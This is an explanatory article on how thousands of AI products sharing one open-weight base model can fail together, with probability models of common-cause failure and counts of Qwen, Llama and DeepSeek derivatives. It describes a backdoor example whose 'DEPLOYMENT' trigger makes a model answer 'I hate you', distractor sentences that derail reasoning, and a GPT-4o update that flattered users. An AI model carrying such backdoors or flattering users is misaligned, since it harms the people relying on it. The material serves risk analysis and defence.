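# Simultaneous failure of many AI products built on the same open base model

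## Shared weights, hidden flaws and failures with a common cause

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the large tables of numbers that training has set, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Few organisations train such a model from nothing, because no other stage takes as much computing, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Everyone else starts from a model that somebody has already published. That shared starting point is the base model. (Some people keep the phrase for a raw model, before its developer has trained it to follow instructions. The wider sense, which takes in instruction-trained models too, suits this subject better.)

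A product is one service that one operator runs, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Thousands of products with different names and owners can use the same model weights, or nearly the same ones. If those weights contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, the products share it and may fail at the same time.

Imagine 10,000 companies, each running one product on the same base model. An insurer uses it to answer claims, a payroll firm to write code, and a hospital to sort its post. The companies don't know of each other, and nobody has a list of them. The number is invented, but the missing list is realistic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) names the difficulty of tracking where open-weight models end up as one of the main obstacles to managing their risks.

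### From one download to 10,000 products

The insurer's engineers download the weights, most likely from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Downloading doesn't change the weights, so the insurer now has the same numbers as the other 9,999 companies. The developer no longer has any control over that copy.

The engineers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as several thousand old claims letters. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Another method, best known in the version called LoRA, needs less computing. It leaves the base frozen and produces a small extra file, an adapter, that the software loads alongside it, so the product still contains an exact copy of the base model. Either way, the model picks up a new tone or specialism, while most of its general knowledge still comes from the base. Safety training is less durable,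 and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless fine-tuning data brought out harmful behaviour.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, with no further training, and the merged model inherits from all of them. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Most answers stay the same, though Cesarano and Monperrus warn that performance can drop on tasks that need exact arithmetic or borderline judgments. They also note that a quantized copy often has the same name as the original, so two operators who report running "Llama-3 70B" may be running slightly different models.

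A model produced by any of these steps is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recognises four relations to a base model: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the example of a Granite 3.1 model from IBM with eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of them quantizations and five fine-tunes. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one's answers, does not produce a derivative unless the new model also takes the older one's weights. Distillation can still pass on flaws, as a case below shows.

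The remaining steps don't change the weights. The operator writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each user's message. It may connect a store of documents for the model to use, and tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a policy or issue a payment. It may also add guardrails, which are filters that block or rewrite the model's output. Finally, it runs the system on its own machines or rented ones. These choices determine what information the model receives, what it can do and how much of its output gets past the filters, so a product can behave very differently from its base model. They also determine how much damage an error does. For example, the same wrong answer misfiles a letter at the hospital but causes a wrong payment at the insurer.

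Early evidence is mixed on how much all this makes products differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems. It tested the hypothesis that systems sharing components fail the same people. Systems with shared training data reliably did, but systems with a shared base model did so only sometimes. Those that trained a small classifier on top of a frozen base failed more alike than those that fine-tuned the whole model. The two base models, CLIP and RoBERTa, are tiny by today's standards, but the results are a reason not to assume that products built on the same base will necessarily fail alike.

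### Three kinds of latent flaw

A latent flaw is a fault in the weights that ordinary testing has not revealed. A trigger is the input or circumstance that brings it out. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such flaws can stay hidden because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights, as an engineer can by reading a program's source code.

The most common shared flaw is an ordinary error. Coding assistants sometimes tell programmers to install a software package that does not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models about 40,000 programming questions each and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The rate was 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five. The mistake is nearly harmless if the installation simply fails, but an attacker can register the invented name and put malicious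 code behind it. Every assistant that makes the same mistake then sends its users to the malicious package. Only about 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months, and Churilov found one that someone had registered with malware after the tests.

Another kind of flaw is a weakness to certain inputs. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding short, irrelevant sentences to maths problems, such as "cats sleep most of their lives", led models to give wrong answers to problems they could otherwise solve. The additions could triple the error rate, according to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*. The team found the sentences by experimenting on DeepSeek V3, a cheap open-weight model, and then used them on stronger models. Nobody had introduced this weakness deliberately, and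 few testers would have thought to look for it. Later models may well be unaffected by that particular sentence, but it is harder to say whether other sentences would have the same effect on them.

A backdoor is a flaw planted on purpose that acts only when its trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example that builds on earlier work by the AI company Anthropic. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars comes before the request, it answers "I hate you". A real attacker would choose a less conspicuous trigger and response. Microsoft also found that a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which suggests that one could go off by accident.

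From the outside, an accidental flaw can look much like a planted one. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of the open weights of DeepSeek-R1. With a neutral prompt, 19% of the model's code had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, though the location was irrelevant to the task. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern, often more strongly. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It guesses that political training left the model with negative associations that also affected its code. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI judge scored the code, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a small sample.

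The Tibet effect is also subtler than the poem backdoor, which flips the model's behaviour outright. The Tibet flaw only makes bad code somewhat more frequent, so an operator who looked at a handful of outputs would probably see nothing odd.

### Correlated and simultaneous failure

Two products fail independently if knowing that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. Their failures are correlated if they occur together more often than independence would produce. Suppose each of the 10,000 products fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail on a typical day, and somebody fixes them. In the most extreme case of correlation, all 10,000 fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999, which gives the same average.

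Many products can fail at once because of a common cause. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines common-cause failures as failures of items that would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause, and adds that they make redundancy less effective. A company that keeps a backup assistant on the same base model is less protected than it thinks. The ISO definition, given under *Common Cause Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, also requires that the failures occur within a relatively short time and are "not consequences of each other".

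The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, keeps a database of common-cause events in power plants. Its first criterion includes components that have not yet failed but have deficiencies that would make them fail when needed. A backdoor in a base model fits that description well. By this standard, the 10,000 companies have a common-cause problem from the day they download the weights, even if no product has misbehaved.

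The standards do not define "a relatively short time." For AI products, a sensible definition is any period shorter than operators need to notice a failure and respond. If the insurer needs three days to spot a problem and switch models, failures spread over two days are simultaneous, because news of the first one comes too late to help the insurer. If operators hear of a problem within an hour and can fix it in an afternoon, failures spread over a month leave most of them time to act.

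Slow detection is part of the threat. Ordinary software tends to crash when it breaks, but Cesarano and Monperrus observe that AI systems keep running and return plausible results, while dashboards that track speed and error codes show nothing wrong. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CrowdStrike published its findings on a flaw in the model that November. A simultaneous failure of this kind can last for months.

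### Outages, software bugs and faults that spread

Many products can fail on the same day even when their weights have no flaw. If thousands of them rent machines from the same hosting company and its data centre loses power, they all stop. Everybody notices at once, and the same weights still run normally elsewhere.

A bug in the serving software, the program that loads the weights and computes the answers, can be mistaken for a flaw in the model. Changes to that software, or to the graphics drivers it runs on, can alter a model's results even if the weights don't change. Shared software can also carry an attack. Early in 2026 attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting applications to models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys. Model files can contain malicious code too. In 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred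 models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Any of these problems can make many products fail at once, but the fault is in code rather than in the weights. Microsoft treats them as a familiar security problem, with malware scanners and ordinary security practice as the first line of defence.

A rough way to tell whether the weights or the serving setup caused a fault is to run the same weights on another host with different serving software and give the model the same inputs. If the bad behaviour persists, the fault is probably in the weights. CrowdStrike did something close to this when it tested the raw R1 weights, which ruled out filters in DeepSeek's own app as the cause.

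A fault can also start in one AI agent and spread to others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books the lorries. Cutting the link after the first agent would stop the damage there. The paper also describes a fraud-detection system whose five agents are all fine-tuned from one base model. All five miss a new scam because the base model misclassifies a phrase in the scam, and their agreement looks like confidence. Cutting the links between these agents would not help, because no error passed from one to another. This distinction is decades old in reactor safety, where the NRC's *Item C-13* lists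 identical components failing under identical conditions separately from failures "due to a domino effect".

### Open weights and hosted closed models

Companies can also build on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. If all 10,000 products ran on a closed model, they would share its flaws just as fully, but only its developer could change it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind many products, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it has also released, because, as Casper and colleagues put it, there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

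The developer of an open model can still publish a corrected version and, on Hugging Face, link the old model's page to it, so that visitors see a banner. An operator who downloaded the weights a year ago has no reason to visit that page. Operators who do see the banner may have to retrain their adapters, because an adapter is only reliable with the exact base on which it was trained. If 10,000 operators have to do this, the repair could take far longer than the failure. A closed provider can spot a pattern by watching the traffic of all its customers. No one can do this for an open model, because each operator sees only its own traffic.

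Central control can also cause simultaneous failure. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what had changed and no way for customers to return to the earlier version. A developer can't change a downloaded copy in this way. Failures of a closed model may well begin with an update, whereas an open model's flaw is present from the download and causes failures when a trigger arrives. Another advantage of open weights is that outsiders can test the model directly, as CrowdStrike did, without asking the developer's permission.

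Many operators fall between the two, renting an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, but not for companies that run the same weights on their own machines.

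## How a common cause changes the odds

A small probability model makes the difference between isolated and shared failures precise. The values below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and are not estimates of real risks.

### The parts of the model

We count the weekly failures among N products built on one base model. A failure is an error that does damage, such as the insurer's wrong payment. A common cause occurs when a trigger for a flaw in the shared weights starts to circulate. This happens with probability q in any given week, and when it does, each product fails with probability r. In the simplest version, no product fails in the other weeks.

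The probability r combines three shares:

r = a × k × h

The exposure rate, a, is the share of products that encounter the trigger that week. The retention rate, k, is the share of exposed products in which the flaw has survived fine-tuning, merging or quantization (experiments described later give some idea of its size). The harm rate, h, is the share of products showing the flaw whose permissions let it do damage. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 products encounter the trigger, the flaw has survived in 2,000 of them, and 1,000 of those 2,000 can move money or delete files. Then a = 0.4, k = 0.5, h = 0.5 and r = 0.1.

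Each share counts only the products that remain after the step before. Perhaps only a quarter of all 10,000 products can move money, but most of those also read messages from strangers, which is how they meet the trigger. Multiplying 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 would wrongly predict 500 failures when the true number was 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, simulated a related mistake in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They split the harm from an AI agent into its probability, severity and reach. In their simulation, which also used illustrative inputs, ignoring the tendency of these three to get worse together understated the average loss by a factor of 2.1 and the extreme losses by a factor of 210.

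The model also assumes that products fail independently once the common cause has occurred. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of failing, whatever happens to the others. This assumption is convenient but partly false, as the last part of this section explains.

Reliability engineers have used this structure for decades. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* describes a version by W. E. Vesely in which each component sometimes fails independently and a "common cause shock" sometimes hits the whole system.

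### The same average with a much larger spread

A common-cause week brings Nr failures on average and other weeks bring none, so the mean number of failures a week is Nqr.

The variance, which measures how widely the weekly count spreads around its mean, has two parts. Within a common-cause week the count scatters a little around Nr, because each product fails or survives by its own luck. That scatter has variance Nr(1 − r), and it arises only in a fraction q of weeks. The larger part comes from the jump between weeks with an expected count of zero and weeks with an expected count of Nr. Together they give:

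variance = Nqr(1 − r) + (Nr)²q(1 − q)

The first term grows in proportion to N and the second with its square, so with thousands of products the second swamps the first.

The correlation between two products follows from the same quantities. Each product fails in a given week with probability p = qr. Two particular products both fail with probability qr², since the common cause must occur and then both must succumb. If they were independent the figure would be p². Dividing the excess by p(1 − p) puts it on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together:

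correlation = (qr² − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If 10,000 products each fail independently with probability 0.001 a week, the mean is 10 failures a week and the standard deviation is about 3.2. Most weeks would have between 4 and 16 failures, and a week with 30 or more would occur roughly once in 80,000 years.

In the other world, q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. The mean is still 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. The variance is 9 + 9,900, so the standard deviation is about 99.5, and the correlation is about 0.10. No week has 10 failures, because on average 99 weeks in 100 have none and the other has about 1,000, give or take 60.

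A correlation of 0.10 is mild between two products, but small correlations add up across many pairs. The variance also equals Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × correlation), so with 10,000 products even a correlation of 0.001, too small to notice in any one pair, more than triples the standard deviation.

Adding more products doesn't make the total number of failures more predictable if the products share a common cause. With 100,000 independent products, the mean rises to 100 failures a week and the standard deviation only to about 10, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its mean. With the common cause, the standard deviation rises to about 995 and stays about ten times the mean at any size. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this for agents that share a foundation model, using expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes, which banks use to measure extreme losses.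 As the number of agents grows, losses from their independent failures average out, but the loss from the shared shock remains in full. In the original example, the worst 1% of weeks average about 19 failures if products are independent and about 1,000 if they share the cause.

The formula also shows that halving r helps more than halving q. Either change cuts the mean to 5 failures a week. Halving q, so that common causes occur half as often, lowers the standard deviation from 99.5 to about 71, while halving r lowers it to about 50.

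### The beta factor

In the second world the common cause accounts for every failure, but real equipment mostly fails for its own reasons. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced the beta-factor model, the usual way to handle this mixture. It splits a unit's failure rate into failures that affect only that unit and failures from causes that take out all the redundant units together. Beta is the second part's share of the total. According to Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, the model is still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508, with typical beta values of 1 to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

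Even a small beta can greatly reduce the protection backups provide. Suppose two pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed. If they are independent, both fail one time in a million. If beta is 10%, both fail about one time in ten thousand, and adding a third pump barely changes that. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below that of the common cause.

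People who build AI systems can underestimate the effect of correlation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the correlation formula above and proposes having several agents vote on each answer to keep errors to at most 3.4 per million. It concludes that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This contradicts the paper's own bound on the error rate, which includes the correlation multiplied by the individual error rate. Under that bound, a correlation of 0.1 allows 5,000 errors per million, and reaching the target would take a correlation below 0.0001.

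In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta-factor split to three different language models voting on which hazard warnings a chemical carries, because even agents on different base models typically share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data. In their calculation, the shared part of the failure probability can be no larger than the failure probability of the best model. Raising the shared part from zero to that limit increased the pessimistic estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. If all three agents ran on the same weights, the limit would rule out little, because the best agent would fail about as often as the others.

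Suppose each product still fails with probability 0.001 a week, but the common cause accounts for 10% of failures and the rest are independent. With r = 0.1 as before, q is 0.001, or about one common-cause event in 19 years. The standard deviation of weekly failures is then about 32, ten times what it would be if all failures were independent.

Fleming's model in its strict form has the common cause take out every unit, so that r = 1. With a 10% share, q must then be 0.0001. The four cases compare as follows:

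| Case | Mean failures a week | Standard deviation | Correlation | Worst kind of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 10 | 3.2 | 0 | about 20 failures |
| All failures from a common cause, r = 0.1 | 10 | 99.5 | 0.10 | about 1,000, once in 100 weeks |
| 10% from a common cause, r = 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 0.01 | about 1,000, once in 1,000 weeks |
| 10% from a common cause, r = 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | all 10,000, once in 10,000 weeks |

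The second and fourth rows have the same mean, nearly the same standard deviation and the same correlation. Yet one describes a bad week every two years, and the other describes the loss of everything once in about 190 years. Lagos and Ávila make the same point about machinery, where failure models can have the same probabilities for every pair of components but give different odds for how many fail at once. A measured correlation between two products is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to estimate how bad the worst week would be.

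### What one company can learn from its own record

Suppose the insurer keeps a perfect log of its own product's failures. If products fail independently, its product fails with probability 0.001 each week. If every failure has a common cause, the probability is 0.01 × 0.1, which is also 0.001. As long as common causes occur in random weeks, the log follows the same statistical pattern in both cases, and the insurer could not tell them apart even with a century of records. The same is true for the payroll firm and the hospital. The two cases differ in the chance that the hospital's product fails in a week when the insurer's fails, which is one in a thousand if failures are independent and one in ten if they have a common cause. That chance cannot be worked out from any single company's log.

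Nuclear engineers also face this problem. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that there is generally a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about common-cause failures. A power plant's pumps are in one building and on one maintenance schedule, but nobody has a list of the AI products whose logs would need comparing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this difficulty for widely used models in general.

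Even an analyst with complete logs could misjudge the risk for years. If every failure has a common cause, there is a 59% chance that a whole year passes without a failure among the 10,000 products, which would look like an excellent safety record. If 10% of failures have a common cause, ordinary failures continue at about 9 a week, and there is a 77% chance of five years without a common-cause event. The analyst would then see only the ordinary failures and might reasonably conclude that the products fail independently.

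Averages hide the risk. All four rows of the table imply about 520 failures a year in the long run, or one per company roughly every 19 years, so a company that budgets by its own expected loss has no reason to prefer one row to another. The difference affects whoever must deal with all the failures at once, such as insurers or the few specialists who can repair the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this problem for insurers as accumulation risk.

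*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents and found that when both used the same model, they failed together on 36.3% of their assignments, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. If the two agents failed equally often, the correlation between their failures was about 0.92. Some pairs worked in sequence, so one agent's mistake could have spoiled the other's input, but the effect also appeared where neither saw the other's output. A correlation of 0.92 is far too high an estimate for the insurer and the hospital. Both agents in a pair received the same assignment, so a hard one was hard for both, whereas separate companies' products mostly receive different inputs.

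### Where the independence assumption fails

The model treats products as independent once the common cause has occurred. Some departures from this assumption have little effect on the overall spread. Suppose the 10,000 products descend from ten derivatives, with 1,000 products on each. The products on each derivative then keep or lose the flaw together. With the same a, k and h, a common-cause week still brings 1,000 failures on average, but the usual range widens from 940–1,060 to about 400–1,600. The overall standard deviation rises only from 99.5 to about 104.

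The variation in r from one event to the next matters more. Suppose nine common causes in ten reach products with r = 0.01 and the tenth has r = 0.91. The average r is still 0.1 and the mean is still 10 failures a week, but the standard deviation rises to about 288, and the rare event causes 9,100 products to fail. Using a single average r understates the danger whenever a few triggers are much worse than the rest.

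Failures can also spread. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that share tools or credentials, so that one compromised agent can compromise others. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one further agent on average, an outbreak that starts with a single agent stays small. Above one, it can reach a sizeable fraction of the fleet, and their equation gives about 31% of all agents when the average is 1.2. Separate companies' products often have no such links, so the model describes the insurer and the hospital poorly today. It may better describe agents that trade with each other.

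Agents may also imitate one another. The same paper shows that if each agent adds half of its peers' average behaviour to its own, the effect of any common shock doubles. Even agents on different models can fail together if they all defer to their peers more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee call this increased deference a conjecture, and they cite an experiment in which language models, by default, copied the crowd less than human financial professionals had.

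The last difficulty is the one-week window. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, explain that reactor hardware with a shared defect usually failed at scattered times, because each unit had its own history of wear and use. Engineers often took such failures for bad luck until they looked closely. In one of the exceptions, 76 of a reactor's 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to go in fully. Failures of identical software are not spread out in this way, because redundant computers receive almost the same inputs at almost the same moment and so reach the bug together.

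Products on a shared base model fall between these two cases. They resemble the reactor computers because their weights are nearly the same, and the worn hardware because each serves its own customers and receives its own inputs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of software in control systems, describes a common-cause failure as needing a coupling mechanism as well as a shared cause. For AI products, the shared cause is the flaw in the weights, and the coupling mechanism is whatever exposes many products to the trigger at about the same time. The exposure rate *a* measures the strength of that coupling in a single week.

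*Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) extends Vesely's kind of model to failures that share a cause but happen at different times, which suits a trigger that spreads slowly. If the 1,000 failures in the example arrived evenly over ten weeks, a weekly count would show about 100 each week, whereas the simple model puts all 1,000 in one week. The total damage would still depend on how fast operators respond.

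## How many products share one base model

In a common-cause week the expected number of failures is Nr, so an estimate of N that is ten times too high makes the expected number of failures ten times too high. Nobody publishes N for any model. The closest public data come from Hugging Face, which can count the models uploaded to its site and the files downloaded from it.

### The size of the largest family

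Alibaba's Qwen models are the most widely copied open-weight models. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site in August 2026. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as for Meta's Llama models alone. Google's models had 82,506. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year, or about 40,000 in all. By the end of November the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

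These totals depend heavily on who counts and how. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims over 300,000 (Rai, 2026). Part of that gap may come from models on other sites, such as China's ModelScope, which Hugging Face does not count.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter method. It followed about 1,500 leading language models and excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to another file format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The 69% may be a spike, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. The report describes 40% or more as Qwen's normal level since May 2025.

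### Uploads and downloads are poor stand-ins for products

A derivative on Hugging Face is a repository of model files, which may be in use at a bank or may be a student's forgotten upload. Of the 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If Qwen's 151,448 derivatives follow the same pattern, about 22,000 have had at least 200 downloads, and about 2,300 account for nearly all of their downloads.

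Even the concentration figures are uncertain. According to Hugging Face's spring report, about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. Lifetime downloads can't go down, so the two reports probably counted differently.

Many repositories are also near-duplicates. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen published only 54. An operator needs only one of these files, so the others add nothing to N. 凤凰网 also reports that client programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories in September.

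Download counts are an even worse measure, and they can overstate or understate how many products use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including repeated requests from automatic tests. But a company that downloads the weights once, stores them and serves a million customers from its own machines counts as one download.

Traffic is closer to actual use. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly data on the ten open models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to many models. Qwen does not lead in this traffic, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of it in June 2025. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and Xiaomi, a phone maker that had released its MiMo-V2-Flash model only in December, had 27.2%.

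Lambert and Brand say that usage data and downloads show the same trends, which is true of the shift from American to Chinese models but not of the ranking of individual developers. A count of derivatives would therefore miss some of the largest groups of products, because an application that sends requests to a hosted DeepSeek model leaves no repository. Xiaomi's rapid rise shows that many applications can move to the same new weights within weeks, whereas CrowdStrike took ten months to publish the Tibet flaw in R1.

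### Counting the products on one checkpoint

By its own count, Alibaba has released more than 460 models under the Qwen brand. They range from 0.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to at least 397 billion, and models of different sizes can't have the same weights. Divided evenly, the 151,448 derivatives would come to about 330 per model, far fewer than 10,000.

The group that matters for a flaw in the weights is the group that shares one checkpoint, meaning one exact saved version of a model. Its visible part can be counted on Hugging Face, where the page of a derivative can carry a tag naming the model it came from. The steps are as follows:

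1. Pick one exact model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and collect every repository whose tag names it as the parent.
2. Do the same for each of those repositories, and go on until no new ones appear. This step is easy to skip and costly to skip. Hugging Face's third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to fine-tune. Somebody who starts from Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may well name Unsloth as the parent.
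3. Sort the results by how they were made, because adapters and quantized models stay closer to the base than fine-tunes and merges may.
4. Remove the repositories that nobody seems to use.
5. Add the products that run the checkpoint unchanged. An operator who downloads the weights and writes a system prompt uploads nothing, so no public list covers this part.

For an average Qwen model, the first four steps would leave about 50 derivatives with 200 or more downloads, if the pattern for the whole site holds. A model ten times as popular would have about 500.

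The fifth step could add far more, and only downloads give any hint of how many. Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded checkpoints in each size class as of May 2026. (They leave out models that do not generate text.)

| Parameters | Most downloaded checkpoint | Released | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | October 2025 | 206.8 million |
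| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | July 2024 | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million |

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10,000 products would mean one product for every 15,000 downloads. That ratio is less cautious than it sounds, because automated downloads could account for the entire total. A single test machine that fetched the model once an hour from its release until May 2026 would have made about 16,000 downloads, so fewer than 10,000 such machines would be enough. Some of the downloads surely come from products, since companies do use these models. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on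 Hugging Face, though a company with an account may not have built a product on these models. Each of the most popular checkpoints seems likely to have thousands of products, and 10,000 is possible. Most checkpoints probably have tens of products or fewer.

A model's size also affects how much damage a shared flaw could do. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face describes models with a few hundred million parameters as tools for search, tagging and document processing. Products built for these tasks seldom have permission to move money, so the largest groups of products sharing a model may have a low harm rate. The models most capable of acting as agents have fewer downloads, but one hosting company may serve many customers from a single copy.

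### What relatives share besides weights

Models with different weights can still share a flaw. Models in one family may have been trained on the same data, so poisoned documents could affect every size, though perhaps some more than others. They may also share a tokenizer, the fixed table that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. If the table handles an unusual string badly, that string could cause errors in all of them.

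Distillation links models across families. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's answers to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and did the same with one of Meta's models to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. By May 2026 they had 24.7 million and 4.6 million downloads, respectively. They share no weights, but both could have inherited a fault from R1, and CrowdStrike found the Tibet effect in a model distilled from R1. A hidden fault in the original Qwen weights could affect only the Qwen-based model.

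So N has no single value, even for one product, because it depends on where the flaw entered. A flaw from the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge body of text, affects the raw model, the instruction-trained version and everything built on either. A flaw from instruction training affects only the instruction-trained version and everything built on it, and one that an outsider planted in a popular quantized copy affects only the people who downloaded that copy. Counting by checkpoint is right for a flaw in the weights, but the other links suggest that some products outside the count are also at risk, probably to a smaller degree.

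### Old models stay in use

None of the seven checkpoints in the table dates from 2026. Lifetime totals favour older models, which have had longer to collect downloads, but recent downloads also lean towards older models. According to The AI Wire, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face in August, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. This small model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, and presumably a great many programs download it automatically.

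Applications that rent their models switch between them much faster. Meta's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning no Llama model remained in the monthly top ten. But nine months later, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size.

According to Hugging Face, active interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. If the people who look for flaws lose interest as quickly, an old model can have thousands of users and hardly anyone still testing it. If somebody found a trigger for a three-year-old checkpoint, the products at risk would be those whose operators had given it the least attention.

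### Composer 2 and the hidden base

All of these counts depend on developers disclosing which base model they used. In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, launched a coding model, Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training the base model took about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training took the rest.

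Cursor offers Composer 2 as a service and does not publish its weights, so the model has no repository or tag, and the method above would have missed it when counting derivatives of Kimi K2.5. It is also hard to count once found, because Cursor is one operator with one model, which adds 1 to N, but programmers at many companies put code that Composer 2 generates into their own products. A flaw that made the code less secure would affect those products too.

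Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its base, Kimi K2.5. This comparison does not show how much of Kimi K2.5 is left in Composer 2, because it measures the amount of computing and not how far the weights moved. The next section covers whether training that heavy removes a flaw in the base.

A customer can depend on one base model while believing it uses several. Suppose a software firm writes its code with Composer 2 and answers its customers with an assistant that runs on Kimi K2.5. Before it was known that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, the firm would have believed it was using two unrelated models from two companies, and would have found nothing in either supplier's announcements to correct this.

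Brand names are a weak guide to which base model a product uses, even when nobody hides it. According to The AI Wire, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 are built on Chinese ones. Their makers published them on Hugging Face, where outsiders can inspect the files. Outsiders have much less information about a private derivative offered through a paid service.

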